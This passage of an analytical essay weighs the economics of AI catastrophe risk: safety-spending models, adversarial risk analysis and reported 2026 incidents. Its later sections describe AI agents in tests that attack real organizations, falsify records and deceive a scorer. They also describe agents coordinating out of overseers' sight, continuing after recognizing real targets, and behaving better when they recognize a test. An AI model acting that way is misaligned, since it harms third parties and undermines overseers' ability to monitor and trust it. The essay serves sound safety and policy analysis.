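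Jones had earlier asked, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. In his model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) summarizes Jones's result as showing that growth is worth the risk only if people have close to logarithmic utility or expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal.

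Under logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. People who are more risk-averse than this soon have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth as they get richer.

A simplified calculation illustrates both conditions. It assumes that people have 40 years left, value each year of life at 4.5 times their current yearly consumption (which gives Jones's total of 180), and would see 2% growth without AI. It ignores future generations and gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. The table shows the largest extinction risk people would accept for each benefit.

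| Relative risk aversion | Largest risk accepted for 10% growth | Largest risk accepted for twice as many years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 54% |
| 2 | 8% | 52% |
| 3 | 4% | 51% |

Risk aversion greatly affects how much risk people would accept for wealth but barely affects how much they would accept for longer life. The most they would accept for wealth is higher than the 1% implied by Weitzman's function, which compares one year of unlimited consumption with the value of a whole life. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on what AI could do for medicine. It also assumes that people cannot get the same benefits more safely by waiting, an option that Bostrom's model includes.

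Thompson objects that such economic models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A system that wanted resources might prefer to trade with humans or tax them, as a long-lived dictator leaves subjects enough to keep producing. Thompson argues that the worst outcome would occur only if people could not punish the system or flee to a rival one, and the system did not care about the future. If this is right, the risk in Jones's model should be lower. But the argument depends on human labour remaining useful to the system. A system that could produce everything it wanted with machines would lose little by taking the land and energy that people need.

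### Models that divide computing power

Jones measures safety spending in dollars, but an AI company can also improve safety by giving safety researchers more of its computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among safety research, research into more capable systems, and serving customers. Its main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything. The example puts the risk of losing control of AI at 75% if this advance happens at full speed. Gan stresses that the figures are one group's judgments, not estimates from data.

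Safety research starts with 5% of compute. Gan asks what happens if customers give up about two months' worth of services, spread over the 18 months, so that safety research can have more compute. The best plan raises safety's share to more than a third of all compute at first and reduces it later, because early discoveries protect every later model. If the risk at full speed is 75%, this plan lowers it to 51%. A 25% risk falls to 14%, and a 5% risk falls to 2.6%.

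Gan does not convert these risks into money. At $10 million a life, even the fall in risk from 5% to 2.6% would be worth about $240,000 to each American, and it would require giving up only a couple of months of one company's services. That trade would pass almost any cost-benefit test if safety research worked as well as Gan assumes. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts. In one test where the danger continued afterwards, a plan with the same budget left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

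*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model to examine whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. The danger limit is just under 5% a month for three companies combined. No advance may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country might then catch up.

Without any safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the research would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months (the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay), but it also has to build the models in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises.

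One plan that works spends the first year entirely on safety research. Compute quadruples during that year, so the company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. The plan is as drastic as many based on worst-case thinking, but new evidence can change it. If safety research is fully as productive as assumed, a plan of this kind can reach the same 8% risk while giving up as little as 4.1% of the value of five years of services.

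Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research produces nothing useful, restricting capability research enough to finish a year late adds 5.4 percentage points to a company's risk, because people are exposed to dangerous AI models for longer. In a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Thompson describes, faster progress can similarly reduce total risk by bringing safety sooner. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so a regulator can use these models to identify what it needs to find out, but not to set the length of a pause.

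### Recommended and actual spending

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. By comparison, figures collected by the research organization Epoch AI suggest that the AI company Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025. Epoch AI divides company spending into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety, and there is no reliable total for the whole industry.

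Gan reports Anthropic's published estimate that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate is based on staff's best efforts to label their work. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of that year. If that week was typical, safety research used at most about $330 million of compute in the quarter, or $1.3 billion a year. The annual figure is less than half a percent of the $290 billion, though it leaves out salaries and every other company.

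The 1% target depends on Jones's disputed assumptions, so this gap does not prove that the industry spends too little. A smaller increase is easier to justify. Another $1.3 billion a year would pay for itself if each year's spending lowered the chance of extinction by one in 2.6 million, counting only American lives. Almost all of that benefit would go to others, so Anthropic would have little financial reason to fund the increase.

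## Why an adversary that searches for weaknesses changes the calculation

In Jones's model, the effect of safety spending depends only on the total amount spent, and Gordon and Loeb assume a fixed chance of attack. Both assumptions suit fires and floods, but they can fail against an adaptive adversary, who sees where the money went and attacks somewhere else. Risk analysts argued for years about this problem in terrorism, and AI researchers have had a similar argument about whether an AI system would search for gaps in its safeguards.

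### Two ports

Suppose a government has $10 million to protect two ports. An attack would cost $120 million at the northern port and $80 million at the southern one. Each $1 million spent at a port cuts the loss there by a tenth of the original amount. Nine of the last ten attacks hit the northern port.

An analyst who relies on that record estimates a 90% chance that the next attack will hit the northern port. Each $1 million spent there saves an average of 0.9 × $12 million, or $10.8 million, compared with $0.8 million in the south. On these figures, the whole budget should go north, which leaves an expected loss of $8 million per attack. But attackers who notice the new defences will go south and do $80 million of damage, ten times what the analyst predicted.

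Game theory is the study of choices that depend on what other people choose. A government using it to divide security money between two ports first considers how attackers will respond. It assumes they will hit whichever port would suffer the greater loss, so it divides the money to make the two losses equal.

| Allocation | Average loss if attackers follow the past pattern | Loss if attackers adapt |
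|---|---|---|
| $10 million north | $8 million | $80 million |
| $6 million north, $4 million south | $48 million | $48 million |

Dividing the money costs an extra $40 million if the attackers keep their old habits and saves $32 million if they adapt, so the government should divide it only if it thinks they are more than about 56% likely to adapt. The government still has to estimate a probability, but it is now estimating how attackers choose their targets rather than which port they will hit.

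Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same contrast for a more general problem in which protection also reduces losses linearly. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources where they have the most effect, whereas the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

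Officials often assess terrorism risk by multiplying three numbers: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula does not account for connections between the three and cannot show how best to divide a budget.

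For example, suppose a gate is unguarded on half of all nights, and intruders come on one night in ten, but only when no guard is there. An analyst who multiplies the 10% threat by the average vulnerability of 50% expects break-ins on 5% of nights, but they will happen on 10%. The formula would give the right answer if the analyst used the chance of success on the nights when intruders come, which is 100%, but that requires knowing how they choose their nights.

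Attack records can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, invented a history in which a group with elite and ordinary members carried out two types of attack.

| Attackers | Successes in type A attacks | Successes in type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
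| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. It looks harder in the bottom row only because elite attackers rarely tried it. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushed attackers towards type B, the success rate in each group would roughly double.

A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. If attackers know how the defender ranks the likely attacks and avoid the top two, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what would work and copy whichever attack the defender thinks is most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will turn out to be right.

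Keeping the forecast secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack under either plan would kill 1 million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. Attackers who cannot learn anything more will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if they can find out whether B would work, they will choose B the 60% of the time that it would, and A otherwise. Protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 from concentrating on B.

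Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, in which the defender considers all the probabilities that fit what it knows and picks the policy with the smallest expected loss under the least favourable of them. In this example, that means protecting against both plans. The method is a limited form of worst-case thinking. If the attackers cannot do the research, protecting against both plans saves 60,000 fewer lives than concentrating on B. A defender who wants to save the most lives on average should protect against both only if the chance that the attackers can do the research is above 62.5%.

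### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. Experts estimated the probability of every step in an attack, including the terrorists' choice of target and agent, much as engineers estimate the chance that a reactor part will fail.

At the department's request, the National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), two years before the broader review that Mueller and Stewart drew on. The council found mathematical mistakes and models more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. It wrote that the probability of such a decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input", because the department had based its figures on past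 events, whereas terrorists look ahead for weaknesses. It advised the department to correct these faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

In the two-port example, if the government and the attackers had to choose at the same time, the attackers would do best to attack the northern port 40% of the time, because no division of the budget could then bring the average loss below $48 million. The 40% is calculated from the losses and the effect of the defences, not from the record of past attacks.

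In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued that experts would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons, and that multiplying these probabilities would have made the danger of the September 11 attacks look negligible. The example is not entirely fair, since any detailed scenario is unlikely and an analyst is supposed to add up the probabilities of all of them. It would be a more serious mistake to give a devastating combination of target and weapon no more weight than an ineffective one, because terrorists are looking for the devastating ones.

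The committee proposed three alternative models, all of which still use probabilities and costs. In one, the government first buys defences within its budget, such as a stock of vaccine. The terrorists see these defences and choose the attack they can afford that has the greatest expected damage. The government then limits the damage with the supplies it has already bought. The National Research Council admitted that this model was "very conservative", because the government prepares for the worst attack available to the terrorists, but considered such preparation good management.

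Replying to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) called this worst-case planning. To choose the deadliest attack, terrorists would need to know which early decisions led to the most harm, which even the government's own models could not always predict. The department argued that a realistic model would use the harm terrorists expect to cause rather than the actual harm. It added that intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities, and that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75–80% of its priorities. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for what terrorists know if the analysts do not know it themselves.

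Both sides had their own work to defend, since committee members had developed some of the recommended models. DHS was right that an all-knowing attacker is a poor model of a small group trying to grow a pathogen. But a more capable attacker weakens that objection and strengthens Brown and Cox's point.

Later work did not settle the dispute. Barry Ezell and colleagues, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defended using experts' probabilities but wanted analysts to test other methods too. A National Academies study of nuclear power plants found that experts could make useful estimates even of how attackers would adapt, though with large uncertainties. Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) reported that the likelihood of a cyberattack was still hard to characterize and that its researchers had no working measure of an attack's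 difficulty.

### A search through ten million plans

An AI system could exploit weaknesses in human review much as terrorists exploit weaknesses in defences. Suppose the system proposes plans for people to check, and one possible plan in a million is harmful but looks safe. If the reviewers receive a thousand plans drawn at random, the chance that any harmful plan passes review is 0.1%. If the system instead searches ten million plans for a harmful one that looks safe, it will almost certainly find one, since the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

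The danger depends on how a system chooses among plans, as well as on how many it examines. A system that examined ten million plans and chose one for reasons unrelated to harm would still choose a harmful one only once in a million times. But if the harmful plans also promise the highest profit, a system that maximizes profit will choose one of them, even though it isn't looking for harm. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* discusses this effect. Optimization pushes towards extreme cases, where a rule that works almost everywhere may fail.

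Yudkowsky's security mindset applies the same idea to engineering. His dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* concerns a company planning drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Ordinary testing would reveal bugs that affect many users, but not flaws that matter only when someone tries to trick the drones into handing over money. Yudkowsky accepts that companies can fix bugs as they appear if their software handles no money or valuable data and cannot hurt anyone. For a new kind of system that faces attack, he thinks security has to shape the whole design from the start. He expects this to add at least two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less.

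He also argues that a little safety work cannot rescue a reckless project. In his view, the chance of success often follows a logistic curve, so a given improvement multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. Multiplying the odds by five raises a 15% chance of success to 47%, but raises a one in a million chance only to about one in 200,000. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and a good reason to work on projects whose outcome is in doubt. But when the loss would be human extinction, even such a small improvement can be very valuable.

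### Different reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris warned that researchers often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. Some of these reasons do not imply that the worst is likely. For example, cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that is secure under this assumption will also be secure in easier conditions. Researchers who think disaster is unlikely may still focus on bad scenarios, because their work makes the most difference there. It can also make sense to guard against many individually unlikely failures at once, since their small chances add up.

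Shlegeris mainly wanted to distinguish an AI system that is working against people from a training process that happens to produce bad systems. A hostile system will look for any gap in its safeguards, so the rarity of gaps offers little protection. Training is not aimed at producing a hostile system, though it might still produce one if most of the systems it could produce were misaligned. But if half of them were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

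The distinction affects which precautions are worth taking. Halving the share of dangerous systems that training can produce halves the risk of getting one. But if a hostile system searches ten million plans for a harmful one that passes review, halving the share that pass hardly reduces the risk, because the system would still find one 99.3% of the time.

Shlegeris concludes that people facing such a system should look for safeguards they can strongly argue are infallible. The example supports a somewhat weaker standard. If reviewers missed only a tenth as many harmful plans, the search would succeed 63% of the time, and if they missed only a thousandth as many, 1% of the time. Imperfect review can therefore work if it improves faster than the system's ability to search. But these figures assume the system tries plans at random, and a capable system would search more cleverly.

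Partial safeguards may also move the danger elsewhere, as they did with the ports. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes a hypothetical prison where staff begin to watch what prisoners do in one office. The prisoners do better work there, but if they are planning a tunnel, they dig it from another office. Similarly, developers who learn to understand part of an AI system's reasoning may make the system more useful without making it safer, because harmful reasoning could move to parts they do not understand.

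### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that people do not use a security mindset in most fields, including raising children, which he considers an important parallel to training an AI. Training does not face adversaries to the same extent as a computer network, although a finished system may have hostile users.

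Pope accepts that a misaligned system would itself be an adversary, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but argues that the training process is not an adversary. The imagined sceptic in *Where does adversarial pressure come from* similarly grants that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat its safeguards, but asks why anyone would have such a system in the first place.

Training might not remove a system that wants influence, because training rewards good performance whatever the motive, and such a system would have a reason to perform well. Developers can also create a search for loopholes without intending to. Suppose that 1% of candidate systems are deceptive and a test catches 90% of those. Discarding every system that fails reduces the deceptive share to about 0.1%. But if developers keep retraining the failures until they pass, they may produce systems that are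 better at hiding deception.

A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* takes a position between Pope's and Yudkowsky's. The commenter argues that developers need a very low failure rate when they try to keep hostile systems from arising, but that they do not yet face a powerful opponent at that stage. In this view, if a random failure produces such an opponent, the failure becomes much harder to correct.

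Suppose training has a 2% chance of producing a hostile system, and such a system would almost certainly find a harmful plan that passes review. The risk of such a plan passing is then about 2%. If reviewers missed only a tenth as many harmful plans, the risk would fall to about 1.3%, but halving the chance of a hostile system would lower it to about 1%. This supports Arbital's advice to focus on building a system that is not adversarial rather than rely on being able to defeat one that is. The 2% is invented, and the case for each precaution depends on its cost and on evidence about whether real systems behave as adversaries.

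### What the opponent's choice leaves open

For accidents with no adversary, such as a flaw in a model that balances electricity grids, analysts should estimate how often the failure happens. They should also estimate how often training produces dangerous systems, allowing for tests that select for concealment. When a person or an AI system can observe the defences, wants to defeat them and can find the gaps, analysts should assume the most damaging response. Against a less capable opponent, this assumption can waste money on defences against attacks that nobody could carry out.

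Even when the assumption is justified, the right budget still depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that attackers will always hit whichever port would suffer more, but the government has not yet decided how much to spend. The first $3.3 million should go to the north port, where each $1 million would save $12 million in an attack. After that, an attack would do equal damage at either port, so each further $1 million has to be split between them and would save only $4.8 million. If the chance of an attack is 5%, no spending is worthwhile. At 10%, the government should spend $3.3 million, and at 30% it should spend $20 million, which is enough to protect both ports completely.

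## What tests and incidents show about AI systems as adversaries

Planning for the most damaging response makes sense only if AI systems look for gaps in their safeguards. In 2026, AI agents from two leading companies broke into the computers of real organizations that nobody intended them to attack. Evaluators had also begun using simulations to measure how often a model would attack targets outside its assigned task.

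### Attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities in independent tests. It sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it.

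AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's ability as well as its inclination to attack. Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but this doesn't show that Astra is four times as inclined to attack. For example, both models might have tried in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding almost every time and Sol about one time in five.

AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. The 29.2% therefore describes what happens once an outer layer of protection is gone, which makes it similar to Walske's limit for weapons in accidents. It does not estimate how often customers would see such an attack.

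In July, AISI ran a test with live internet access and found 19 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI knew of no resulting harm. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and disabled their classifiers. This setup explains how the agents could reach real targets, but not why they chose targets outside the exercise.

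### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

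Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognizes four out of five tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will measure a rate of about 2%. Running a thousand times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2%. Bostrom's repeated tests would therefore understate the danger of such a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into software. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

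*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

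Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had found it, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer.

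Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal answers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators thought an agent was after reference solutions. The outside investigators had better evidence of motive because they could search about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The attack was pointless in any case, since OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

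These agents behaved as adaptive adversaries towards the scorer. They read a published description of the test, predicted a defence and worked together for days to defeat it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. They learned to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of which were small trials.

There is much less evidence that the agents were hostile to people. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents falsified records to fool the scorer but made no apparent attempt to disguise their written reasoning, even when they acknowledged in it that the attack was unauthorized. A few agents refused to take part.

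OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced these attempts. This is evidence that developers can unintentionally train a system to search for loopholes. It does not show that training produces systems that want power, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

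### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open by mistake.

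| Model | What it did | What it did on seeing signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Decided it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

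Anthropic regards these breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is reasonable for the early part of each run, when the models had been told everything around them was simulated. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognized that it had reached a real company and continued.

Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but it went ahead after persuading itself that it was in a test. This mistaken belief removed a reason for restraint in a hacking exercise, whereas Apollo Research found that awareness of being tested made OpenAI's models behave better in tests for deception. Artificial settings can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers cannot correct for the error without knowing its direction.

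### Why the events count against frequency-based estimates

An analyst who relied on public reports in June 2026 would have missed both series of events, although Anthropic's breaches had begun in April and OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission in May. Anthropic managed to contact two of its three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

Later disclosures suggest that public reports still cover only some incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face,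 other companies* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Other counts are larger. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures count different things, so they cannot be combined into a rate.

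Even an accurate count would be hard to use because such rates depend on the exercises chosen and how the model is set up. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single exercise whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

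The agents also influenced one another. During the main attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them (at least 480) quickly joined in. If each had decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining, about five would have joined. Assuming independence would have been a serious mistake here, as it was for the bomb at Goldsboro.

Developers also cannot estimate the expected loss from a weakness they don't know about. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents combined flaws nobody had discovered before, as we would expect from the argument about search.

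### Why they also count for ordinary risk management

The known losses were small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Both companies fixed the weaknesses, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own breaches. People noticed a failure, limited it and learned from it, as Lampson said they do in everyday security.

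Much of the remedy was also ordinary. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models for signs of misconduct but had not done so in the tests in question. It calculated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring with knowledge of the attack. A cost-benefit analyst would approve extending an existing safeguard to risky tests without needing a theory of catastrophe.

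Detection became faster too. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came nearly eight weeks after an agent first gained unauthorized internet access. According to California's complaint, when another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it.

The small losses make containment look more effective than it was. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack, and OpenAI identified itself as the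 source five days later. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack also faded because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped them deceive the scorer.

In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

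### What the incidents cost

The response probably cost far more than the direct damage, though nobody has published a total. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company cited "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

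The July attack does not account for all of that cost, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability as a reason for stronger safeguards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that after the September escape, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, this time for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI set agents to attack its own defences, and they found more unknown flaws and reached the live internet.

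Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Inc. Russia mentions reports of a delay to another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the delay is connected to the incidents.

These pauses are better judged against the losses they might prevent than against five datasets and some stolen login details, which make them look extravagant. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If such an attack would cost $300 billion and a pause cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the pause would break even by lowering the chance of the attack by a third of a percentage point. Amodei's forecast is one executive's judgment,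 and nobody has measured how much a pause reduces the risk, but the case for pausing does not depend on assuming the worst case.

The companies' legal costs may be a poor measure of the danger they create. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that the METR and Redwood investigators used in six days. A court might count many more violations, and the state is also seeking damages and an order to change OpenAI's practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

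### Recovery from a more capable system

Everyone involved in these incidents could still switch the agents off. The record therefore contains only failures that people survived and could study, and it is weak evidence of how often they could survive and study a stronger system's failures. Even if all 80 incidents that California alleges were independent and recoverable, the rule of three implies that the chance of the next one being unrecoverable could still be as high as about 4%, and that limit would apply only to systems like those already tested.

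It is unclear whether more capable models behave worse. In AISI's simulation, the more capable model completed more unrequested attacks, but in Anthropic's breaches, only the newest model stopped when it recognized a real target. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but that question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

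Recovery in July also depended on records that the agents had tried to alter. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent erasing past entries but could not rule it out. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not be sure that it had not misled them.

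## What insurers will and will not cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while researchers who misjudge the danger of an AI system rarely suffer for it. Insurers' prices and the risks they refuse are therefore a separate kind of evidence about AI risk. Insurers now cover many everyday AI failures but offer almost no cover for a catastrophe.

### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six and applies them to AI. The table gives the paper's verdicts on two kinds of failure and extends the same tests to loss of control.

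| Condition | False answers from a chatbot | Failure of an AI model that thousands of companies use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met | Mostly met |
| Insurers can estimate their probability and size | Met | Partly met | Disputed |
| Customers suffer losses independently | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met | Not met |
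| The premium is affordable | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Customers do not cause losses deliberately or through carelessness | Met | Met | Unclear |

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honour it. The loss was small, and the error did not cause other companies' chatbots to fail on the same day.

Loss of control would usually be an accident from the developer's point of view. But in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that traditional policies do not adequately address whether an exclusion applies when an AI agent deceives its own developer. Misuse is deliberate, but insurers do cover deliberate acts, such as burglary, when someone other than the customer commits them. However, insurance can encourage criminals. Some scholars find that it made ransomware more profitable because insured victims could pay the ransom.

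Insurers can sometimes estimate a risk that has not yet caused losses. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear power station premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas an official estimate had put it at once in 20,000. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers closer to the truth. The insurers also limited what each policy would pay, so they did not rely entirely on their estimate.

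The need for losses to be independent is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and $140 million will cover them in more than 999 years out of 1,000. It can charge each company slightly more than the expected loss of $10,000.

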